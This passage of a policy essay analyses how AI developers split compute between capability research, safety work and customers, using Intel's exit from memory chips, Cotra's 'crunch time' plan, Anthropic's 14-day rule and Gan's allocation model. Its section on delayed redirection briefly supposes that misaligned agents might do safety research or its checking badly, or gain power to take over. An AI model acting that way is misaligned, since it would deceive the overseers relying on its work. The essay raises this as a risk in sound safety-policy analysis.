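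Lovallo and colleagues say that they cannot prove causality. They still conclude that policies to increase the flow of capital are likely to be beneficial, but a correlation alone does not justify that conclusion. In the McKinsey Quarterly article, Lovallo and his co-authors concede that persistence is sometimes wise, for instance when switching costs are too high. They add that companies in capital-intensive industries often have to commit resources more than five years ahead. AI developers now have to do the same, at least for chips and buildings.

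Even a proven effect on profits would be a poor guide to safety research, because a company that is good at moving resources to their most profitable use could be equally good at moving them away from safety.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel's history shows that a company can shift some of its resources faster than others. Intel was founded in 1968 to make computer memory chips, and for a few years it had nearly the whole market. Its main product was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds data only while the computer keeps refreshing it. From 1970 a smaller team worked on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, which managers saw as a minor part of the business. The memory developers had a new building in Oregon, while the processor designers had a corner of a factory, according to Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*, which quotes at length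 from the memoir of Andy Grove, then Intel's president.

Japanese companies overtook Intel in memory in the early 1980s with better and cheaper chips. At about the same time, IBM's personal computer created a large market for Intel's processors, and Intel ran short of factory capacity.

Robert Burgelman of Stanford describes Intel's rule for such shortages in a podcast on Metacast. The company gave extra capacity to the product with the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Suppose a wafer of memory chips earned $200 more than it cost to make, and a wafer of processors earned $2,000 more. Switching 100 wafers a month from memory to processors would add $180,000 to monthly profit. A production planner could make that change at an ordinary meeting without anyone asking whether Intel was still a memory company.

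After enough of these meetings, Intel had mostly stopped making memory. When its leaders decided to leave the business, only one of its eight factories still made memory chips. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) reports that DRAM brought in 5% of sales by 1984. Yet many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company when its share of that market had fallen to 2 or 3%, according to Stanford GSB (1996).

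The margin rule did not apply to research. Burgelman says memory kept a high share of the research budget while its share of factory capacity fell. Intel was therefore developing new generations of a product it was phasing out of production.

Grove dates the decision to a conversation in mid-1985. He asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered at once that the new boss would get Intel out of memory. Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

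The exit from memory chips took another year to carry out. Intel's managers had two arguments for staying, which Grove compares to religious dogmas. One was that engineers perfected each new manufacturing technique on memory chips, which were easier to test, before using it on other products. The other was that customers wanted a supplier with a full range. The head of the memory business could not accept the exit and eventually took another job. His replacement stopped research on new products but persuaded Grove to let the team finish the work it had started, although both men knew that Intel had no plans to sell the result.

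That last decision closely resembles the radar-proof plane, and Grove blames it on emotion. The argument about manufacturing techniques, however, concerned future benefits, so it was a legitimate reason to hesitate, even if the people making it were also attached to their work. The argument about customers proved wrong as soon as Intel tested it. Most customers had already found other suppliers, and some said Intel had taken a long time. The Oregon developers had also seen the exit coming and moved to processors more willingly than Grove expected.

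Historians disagree about how much of this happened without the leaders. In his 1994 study *Fading Memories*, Burgelman argued that middle managers had in effect made the choice in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove endorsed it later. Lécuyer gives the two leaders more credit. In his account, the heads of manufacturing decided in 1983, with Moore and Grove's support, to reserve capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips. He also dates the important decision to November 1984, when Moore and Grove chose not to put a new one-megabit DRAM into production. Grove wrote about ten years after the events, and his office scene may compress several decisions into one.

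On either account, Moore and Grove approved of the rule of moving factories towards profitable chips well before they were ready to say that it was taking Intel out of the memory business.

The delay probably did less damage than Grove's story implies. Intel's sales fell by 22% between 1984 and 1986, it lost $200m in 1986, and it laid off nearly 5,000 people. But DRAM was by then too small a part of Intel's business to account for most of this. Lécuyer blames much of it on a price war in another type of memory chip and on Intel's inefficient factories. Rumelt also notes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that leaving DRAM was easier because the processor business was profitable and expanding.

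### Rules for dividing compute

An AI developer could shift its compute the way Intel shifted its factories. Suppose it gives each free chip to the job with the highest expected revenue per hour over the next quarter. Customers pay $4 an hour, a training experiment should add $3, and a test for deception adds nothing. The test gets no chips until the developer has met all demand for the other two uses. The developer has then stopped safety research, though its leaders may still sincerely describe safety as a priority.

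Ranking by expected value would reverse the order. Suppose the test needs a million chip-hours and has a 1% chance of preventing an incident that would cost the company $1bn. Its expected value is $10m, or $10 per chip-hour, so it ranks first. But the 1% is a guess, while the $4 comes from an invoice. If people dispute only the guess, the rule will gradually favour customers.

Anthropic evidently doesn't follow a simple rule of this kind, since it kept most of its compute for research and internal use while customers were waiting. OpenAI's system of credits also leaves the largest decisions to executives' judgement.

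Rules can also move compute towards safety. OpenAI's requirement to monitor certain models works like Intel's margin rule in reverse, because every hour of monitored inference adds about 12 minutes of monitoring without anyone having to argue for it case by case. But the rule only provides monitoring, just as Intel's rule moved factory capacity but didn't change its research budget. A developer that wants more research into why models misbehave needs a separate rule for it, or an executive who keeps insisting on it.

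### Looking for sunk costs at an AI developer

None of the studies above examined an AI developer, so any claim that sunk costs affect these companies is an inference from other settings. The effect is most likely to appear in a large training run with disappointing results. Suppose a run has cost $400m and needs another $100m. The developer should finish if the model would be worth $150m to it, and stop if the model would be worth only $60m. If it finishes, outsiders can't tell which case applies, because both look like a company completing a bad model because it has already spent so much.

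Decisions about release carry more risk. A developer that finds a safety problem in a finished model has already paid for all the training, and its managers may convince themselves that the problem is minor. The inflated forecasts in the plane experiment suggest how this could happen without dishonesty.

Long contracts for chips resemble the theatre tickets, and the mistake would be to let the price paid for a chip affect which job runs on it. If Anthropic's managers felt that the compute they bought at high short-term prices in 2026 had to earn back its cost, they might use it to serve customers when a safety experiment would be more valuable.

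Safety researchers could make the same mistake with a method they have spent years on.

In most of the public cases, companies abandoned work they had already spent heavily on. OpenAI dropped its Sora video models despite what it had invested in them, and it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after paying for the training. Anthropic's interpretability team gave up its main goal. But companies announce the projects they stop and rarely mention those they should have stopped. These cases therefore show that past spending doesn't always keep a project going, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

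Internal records could show whether past spending affects which projects managers continue. An evaluator would need projects with similar prospects but different past costs. Suppose that 200 projects each need another $1m and that independent forecasters expect each to return $0.8m. Half have already cost $10m each and the other half $1m each. If managers continue 60 of the more expensive projects and only 20 of the others, expected future returns can't explain the difference. The forecasts should come from people outside the projects, because past spending may have made the teams too optimistic.

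Accidents would be an even better test. A hardware fault might force one team to repeat a month of work, which raises what the project has cost without changing how promising it is. If managers then became more reluctant to cancel that project than to cancel similar ones, that would be good evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Changes of leadership are less informative. A new research head may cancel her predecessor's projects because she doesn't share his need to justify them, or just because she has different opinions.

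### Fast growth and young companies

When spending grows quickly, past spending is small compared with current spending. If a developer's spending on compute grows 3.8-fold every year, as Anthropic's recently did, its spending in all earlier years adds up to only about 36% of this year's. At a company that has long grown by 10% a year, the earlier total is about ten times this year's spending. Last year's budget is also a weaker guide to this year's when most of the chips are new, since someone has to decide how to allocate them.

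Another reason the studies of corporate budgets fit AI developers imperfectly is that they cover companies whose divisions sell different products and could often survive on their own. At OpenAI or Anthropic, most teams work on the same few models, so cutting one team can hurt the others. Google and Meta have older and more separate businesses, so they are more like the companies in these studies.

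But growth can also protect a bad project. Intel's memory business was already losing money in 1983, when demand for processors was so strong that customers were pleading for more. Grove wrote, "We persevered because we could afford to." Intel's leaders faced the problem only after orders collapsed in mid-1984. A developer with over $100bn in cash can likewise fund an unpromising line of research for years without anyone having to defend it.

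Being young doesn't protect a company much either. Intel was not quite 17 years old when Grove and Moore had their conversation, and it already had beliefs about itself that its managers couldn't discuss calmly. OpenAI is about 11 and Anthropic about 5. If Staw's result holds up, escalation should be greatest when the people who made the original bets are still in charge, as founders are at both companies.

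Grove's question to Moore got around this by letting them judge the memory business as if someone else had built it. A developer could do the same formally by having an executive other than the one who approved a project decide whether to continue it. That executive would have less to justify, but would also know less about the work and could cancel a project that was about to succeed.

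## Moving resources to safety early or late

A developer that doesn't want to change course now can keep most of its compute and staff on capability research and plan to move them to safety when its models are close to becoming dangerous. By then AI agents may be doing much of the research, so the developer would mostly be reassigning those agents rather than people.

Waiting to move resources to safety can be attractive because a developer may later have more agents, each more productive. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents and gives 5% of them to safety, which comes to 600 agent-months over a year. Giving half of them to safety for the whole year would raise that to 6,000. If the developer has four times as many agents a year from now, and each gets twice as much done, putting half of them on safety for just three months would yield the equivalent of 12,000 of today's agent-months.

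### Redirecting AI labour at crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024, discussed this plan at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The episode was recorded in October 2025, and Cotra has since joined METR, according to a summary by Wilbin.

Cotra uses the term "crunch time" for the period when AI systems begin to automate AI research. She thinks that, by default, it might last only about 12 months before someone builds a superintelligence that people can't control. In the plan she describes, a developer uses each generation of models to study, align and control the next, while other agents work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. She says the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this.

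The plan can be combined with a slowdown. A developer could put any share of its AI labour into making AI better, from nearly all of it at full speed to none in a complete pause. Cotra would much prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years rather than one.

She thinks the plan works only if AI is very useful for safety research for at least six months before it becomes uncontrollable, and developers can see that window coming. It fails if models go from useful to uncontrollable within weeks. It could also fail if models become very good at AI research but stay poor at everything else, because the developer would know that time was short but have no agents that could do the other work.

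### Agents as research staff

An AI agent switches research topics when someone gives it a new instruction. It doesn't lose a reputation or resign, and the developer can copy it thousands of times, so most of the difficulties of reassigning human researchers don't apply. Cotra points out that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and that the people she knows who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. If agents are bad at some kinds of safety work, a developer whose models are good at AI research could use them to train better agents for that work.

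In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The figure includes all the time agents ran, whether or not their work was useful.

These agents still depend on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. At the August ratio, a developer that moved 3,100 agents to safety would need about 1,000 people who knew enough about safety to direct them. That number should fall because the ratio is rising quickly, but a developer can't simply reassign its agents to safety if few of its staff know what to tell them to do.

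Agents may not be able to fill this gap. Cotra expects AI to help less the further a task is from machine-learning research and software engineering, and in 2025 she found it much worse at her own work, such as deciding on grants, than at her friends' research. If agents mostly reuse existing ideas, they could run thousands of variations on a known test for deception, but they would help less if the known tests were wrong.

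### What could go wrong with waiting

An agent can start on a new problem immediately only if someone has already provided a well-defined task, a secure place to run code, permission to look inside the models it studies, and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Capability researchers have spent years building these things. After OpenAI tightened its security in the summer of 2026, some jobs waited for weeks. A developer that tried to redirect most of its agents within three months could lose much of that time to similar delays.

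The results would also be hard to check. Cotra expects AI to be best at work where success is quickly apparent, such as code that either runs or doesn't. Safety research often lacks such quick feedback. If 10,000 agents each wrote one report and each report took two hours to check, one person would need 500 working weeks to check them all. Other agents could do the checking, but if the models are misaligned, both the agents writing the reports and those checking them may have reasons to do the job badly. As Cotra sees it, developers must choose between checking everything, which slows the work down, and trusting the agents, which might give them the power to take over. She is fairly optimistic that developers can get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust.

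Others are less optimistic. Nathan Labenz, who rebroadcast the interview as *It's Crunch Time* on The Cognitive Revolution, worries that people don't yet understand AI well enough to bet that self-improving AI will turn out well. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes the developers' approach as improving today's alignment and monitoring techniques bit by bit and hoping for the best. He thinks most of their leaders have no better plan, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

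Cotra herself thinks the plan would most likely fail because developers never carried it out. Developers say they will use AI for safety but don't say how much, and competitive pressure will be greatest at crunch time. A developer with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put only 100 of them (0.1%) on safety. She also doubts that a large company can make any sudden change of this size. She would rather see developers raise safety's share of their internal AI use steadily as the models improve, and report how they divide their human labour, AI labour and training effort.

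Some people at the developers think it is nearly time to move resources to safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the day the company published its agent figures that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Constantin, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, 2026).

Some safety work, such as building factories and stockpiles of vaccines or protective equipment, takes too long to put off until better agents are available. Cotra also suggests that people specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at later.

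### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic has adopted a small rule that lets safety researchers use its best new models first. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and other safety work are exempt.

Amodei announced the rule in the same essay as the six-week delay to pretraining. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The article also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

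The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic very little, because capability researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them 20% faster than the old one did, they lose a little over two days of progress by going without it for 14 days. With a 75-day wait, they would lose 12 or 13 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

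Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. A project to make agents better at finding their own mistakes could plausibly count as either. The rule also doesn't require the safety teams to use the new model. But it gives Anthropic regular practice at assigning its newest agents to safety work, so the company should find out which tasks, permissions and checks are missing before it has to redirect agents on a larger scale.

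### Gan's model of the choice

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when a developer should move compute to safety and where that compute should come from. Gan starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

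Gan studies the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it beats top human experts at nearly everything. If the starting shares don't change, this period lasts 18 months. He assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and that it also rises as the models improve.

Suppose the developer moves 5 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety. This doubles safety compute and cuts research from 50% to 45%, so the pace falls to √(45/50), or about 95%, of what it was. The developer then reaches the end of the period in about 18.6 months instead of 18.

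Doubling safety compute doesn't double what the developer learns. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it already runs, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If safety's share is *s*, the speed of learning compared with the starting point is:

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

At 10% this is 1.21, so learning speeds up by about a fifth.

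What the developer learns from safety research reduces risk from then on. At its starting speed, this research halves the risk at any given level of capability about every eight months. Part of that risk builds up each month the developer operates a model at that level, and part comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. If the risk over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets *H* at 1.39 for the starting shares, so the probability is 75%.

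The table compares several ways of dividing compute. Gan gives the results for the starting shares and the three plans marked with an asterisk. The other results come from putting different shares into his formulas.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Move 5 points from research | 45% | 10% | 45% | 63% |
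| Move 5 points from customers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Constant larger safety share* | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Large safety share until about month 12* | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Safety share falling in stages until about month 15* | 50% | Over a third at first, then down to 5% | The rest | 51% |
| Large safety share only after about month 15 | 50% | 5%, then 29% | 45%, then 21% | 72% |

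Under each of the last four plans, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. If the developer makes this sacrifice early, the probability falls from 75% to 51%. If it waits until the models are halfway to the endpoint in capability, the probability falls only to 72%.

### Why early safety work is worth more

A discovery that halves the risk is worth more when most of the risk still lies ahead. Suppose a developer expects a risk of 2% this year, 4% next year and 6% the year after. A discovery now would halve the risk in all three years and avoid about 6 percentage points, while the same discovery at the start of the third year would avoid only 3. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the risk falls in the second half of the capability gains. But those gains arrive so fast that a developer that waits for them has only three months left to learn anything.

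Customers also lose less if they give up compute early, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models for them to use.

Gan assumes that by the end of the period better models have made capability research ten times as fast at any given amount of compute, but safety research no faster. This leaves out the best argument for waiting, which is that better models could speed up safety research too. But his conclusion that safety's share should fall over time relative to the customers' share doesn't depend entirely on this assumption. He shows that a threefold rise in the productivity of safety research could not reverse it. By his formula, even a tenfold rise would not reverse it at full speed.

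The conclusion is more sensitive to another assumption in Gan's formula, that learning depends on safety's share of the chips and not on their number. Under this assumption, the developer learns as much from giving safety 5% of its chips in the first month as in the seventeenth, when it has about six times as many. If learning also grew with the square root of the number of chips, and safety research became ten times as productive, the developer should at first raise safety's share relative to customers'. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for research that needs a lot of compute and that better agents can largely do themselves, and weakest for work that mainly takes time.

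Gan's "early" is also later than it sounds, because his period starts when AI has fully automated coding. The heavy spending on safety lasts for most of that period. Cotra's crunch time starts at roughly the same point, and both would have developers make a large shift then. Gan's results don't directly cover how much a developer should spend on safety before that.

### Customers or capability research

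Customers lose something whether compute for safety work is taken from them or from capability research. Taking it from them reduces the service they get now, while taking it from research delays both better models and the chips that will become available to serve them when the research finishes.

Gan compares taking more compute from research with taking more from customers, after the compute for the constant plan has come out of the customers' share and left them with 35.2% of the total. Each further percentage point taken from research delays the finish by about three days, but it cuts the risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability.

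Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many of the released chips customers can use once research finishes. If they can use all of them at once, their share rises from 35% to 95% that day, so they lose a lot of service for each day of delay. In that case, taking compute from customers removes about a third more risk per unit of lost service than taking it from research. If customers can use at most 45% of the chips, they lose much less from a delay, and taking compute from research removes about a third more risk per unit of lost service. The two options are equally good when customers can use at most 63.5% of the chips.

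But a developer that had built AI better than any human expert would probably go on to build something even better. Few chips would then go to customers, so by Gan's own reasoning, capability research should give up compute too. Capability research should also give up compute if customers have already given up many chips, because each further chip they lose matters more to them.

Extra compute for safety should always come from capability research if that research uses more than 64% of a developer's compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and he concludes that Anthropic should take any extra safety compute from research. He may be right, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research itself. Tom's Hardware estimated that the share without free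 users was at least 66%, and subtracting roughly 4% for safety lowers that minimum to about 62%, just below Gan's 64% threshold.

The answer also depends on how much customers value their last few chips. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of its quantity. If value rises closer to proportionally, the chips for safety should come from customer service even when customers couldn't use the released chips. If it levels off faster, some should come from research as well.

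### Committing before the facts are known

Developers often say they need flexibility because nobody knows yet which safety research will work. Gan tested how much a developer would lose by committing early. He took 13 versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger AI models, and whether it also advances capability. He then chose one fixed division of compute for all 13 versions and compared it with the best fixed division for each version.

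In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the commitment raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. The increase was this small because a given division of resources causes the same delay and lost service however productive the research turns out to be, and the ranking of the divisions that keep those losses acceptable hardly changes.

When safety research also advances capability, the commitment can lead to a loss of 5.9 points even if customers can use all the released chips. A given safety share then delays progress less than the developer expected, so the developer could have chosen a larger one. Pachocki's view that alignment and general progress are closely tied suggests that this is the more realistic case, so a developer that commits early should expect to find that it could have promised more.

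Gan compared fixed shares only with other fixed shares. The plan that starts high and falls in stages does almost 7 points better than the constant one, so a promise such as OpenAI's 20% pledge would ideally include a schedule.

### What the 75% and 51% depend on

These probabilities are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the risk at 40% if the government required developers to show that they were operating safely. Gan interprets the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. On that interpretation, he says, the research is productive.

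The best plan of the same kind reduces a starting probability of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%. In each case total risk, *H*, falls by a little under half. The size of the fall depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be, and it would be much smaller if current safety research achieves very little.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period ends. If the danger continues, one version of the model with a fixed division of compute gives a probability of catastrophe above 99%.

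He lists other limits himself. The model covers one developer and represents competitors only by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late, which understates the pressure to keep going near the end. At full speed, the models in his scenario cover about 1% of the distance to the endpoint in the first month and 25% in the last, so a competitor gains far more from a month's head start late in the period than early on.

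### Adding switching costs to the model

In Gan's model, the developer can change its shares instantly and without cost. The model leaves out the work of retraining researchers and rebuilding systems, which is a large omission for a plan that multiplies safety compute fivefold on the first day.

Suppose the extra safety compute achieves nothing for the first three months, while staff learn the work and engineers build the tools. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 52% to about 58% in the plan with a large safety share until month 12, and from 58% to about 61% in the constant plan. Starting with a large share is still better, but its advantage falls from more than 5 percentage points to about 3. The developer could avoid this loss by starting to prepare three months before the period begins. This delay therefore strengthens the case for moving some people and building tools before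 the compute arrives.

A shortage of researchers could matter more than a delay. If a safety team can make good use of only 10% of the chips, giving it more leaves the probability at about 65%. AI agents could help the team use more chips, as long as somebody has learned how to direct them.

The difficulty of changing course repeatedly matters less. Gan's best plan can change the shares up to 11 times in 18 months, which is too often for any real organisation, but the plan with a single change comes within about one point of it.

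Moving the compute back could be harder than Gan assumes. In the single-change plan, customers lose almost half their compute for a year and then return at once. Real customers might have signed up with a competitor by then. Gan measures customers' service but not the company's revenue, and the developer would still have fixed payments to make for its chips. If lost revenue forced the developer to abandon the plan after six months, it might have done better with a smaller shift that it could sustain. This is a reason to take part of the compute from research, where the main loss is time.

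Switching costs make the already poor result of late redirection worse. A developer that waits until about month 15 has only three months left, and a three-month startup delay would use them all.

### Minimum shares set by law

The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government set how leading AI developers divide their compute. Each developer would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise as auditors learned how to enforce it.

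Cotra explains why an ordinary law of this kind would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to decide what counts as safety research, and regulators don't have enough people with the technical knowledge to question every team leader. The AI Futures Project would try to avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish the code and results of all work that counts towards the safety minimum, with limited exceptions. A developer could still use those chips for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results free. Auditors inside the company would only have to check that the work was published and that the other 70% of the chips served customers.

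The forecasters who made the proposal assume that published safety research would still advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. By Gan's rule, a developer that cut its capability research from 50% of compute to an effective 10% would progress at √(10/50), or 45%, of its former pace, given the same models and total compute. His 18-month period would last about 28 months. The extra ten months is close to the longest delay the forecasters think the United States can accept, since they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

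Publication would lead developers to keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, so researchers might end up studying models unlike the ones that matter. The proposal lets developers ask auditors to keep some details secret. Developers could also weaken the customer minimum by paying an outside company to use their models to generate training data and then buying the data back. The group would forbid them to buy such data or to train on customers' conversations.

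The group's own main objection to a constant share is that it slows progress most when capabilities are low. The group would rather gain time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems are better at helping with safety. It would therefore eventually prefer a limit on each developer's total risk, which outside experts would assess. But it admits that developers could more easily influence such a limit and a hostile government could more easily abuse it.

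Other critics doubt the enforcement. thezvi worries that risk reports and audits won't be enforceable. Auditors checking a minimum share would also need the same full access as an employee, which developers have so far not given outside evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than limit compute.

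Under the proposal, a company that started from Gan's shares would have to take away nine-tenths of its capability researchers' compute, and its safety teams would eventually have five times as much as before. Developers can reassign chips that fast, but they probably can't add enough people who know how to use them for safety as quickly. Starting the minimum at 5% would help by giving developers time to train staff and build tools before it rose.

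The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government and developers to try out a safety minimum of 5 to 20% now, even though its members disagree about whether to slow AI development aggressively today. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses less confidence that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but also warns that moving resources away from the riskiest research will be impossible without preparation. A government that waits until AI has fully automated coding may change its mind before then. Developers may also have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached this one.
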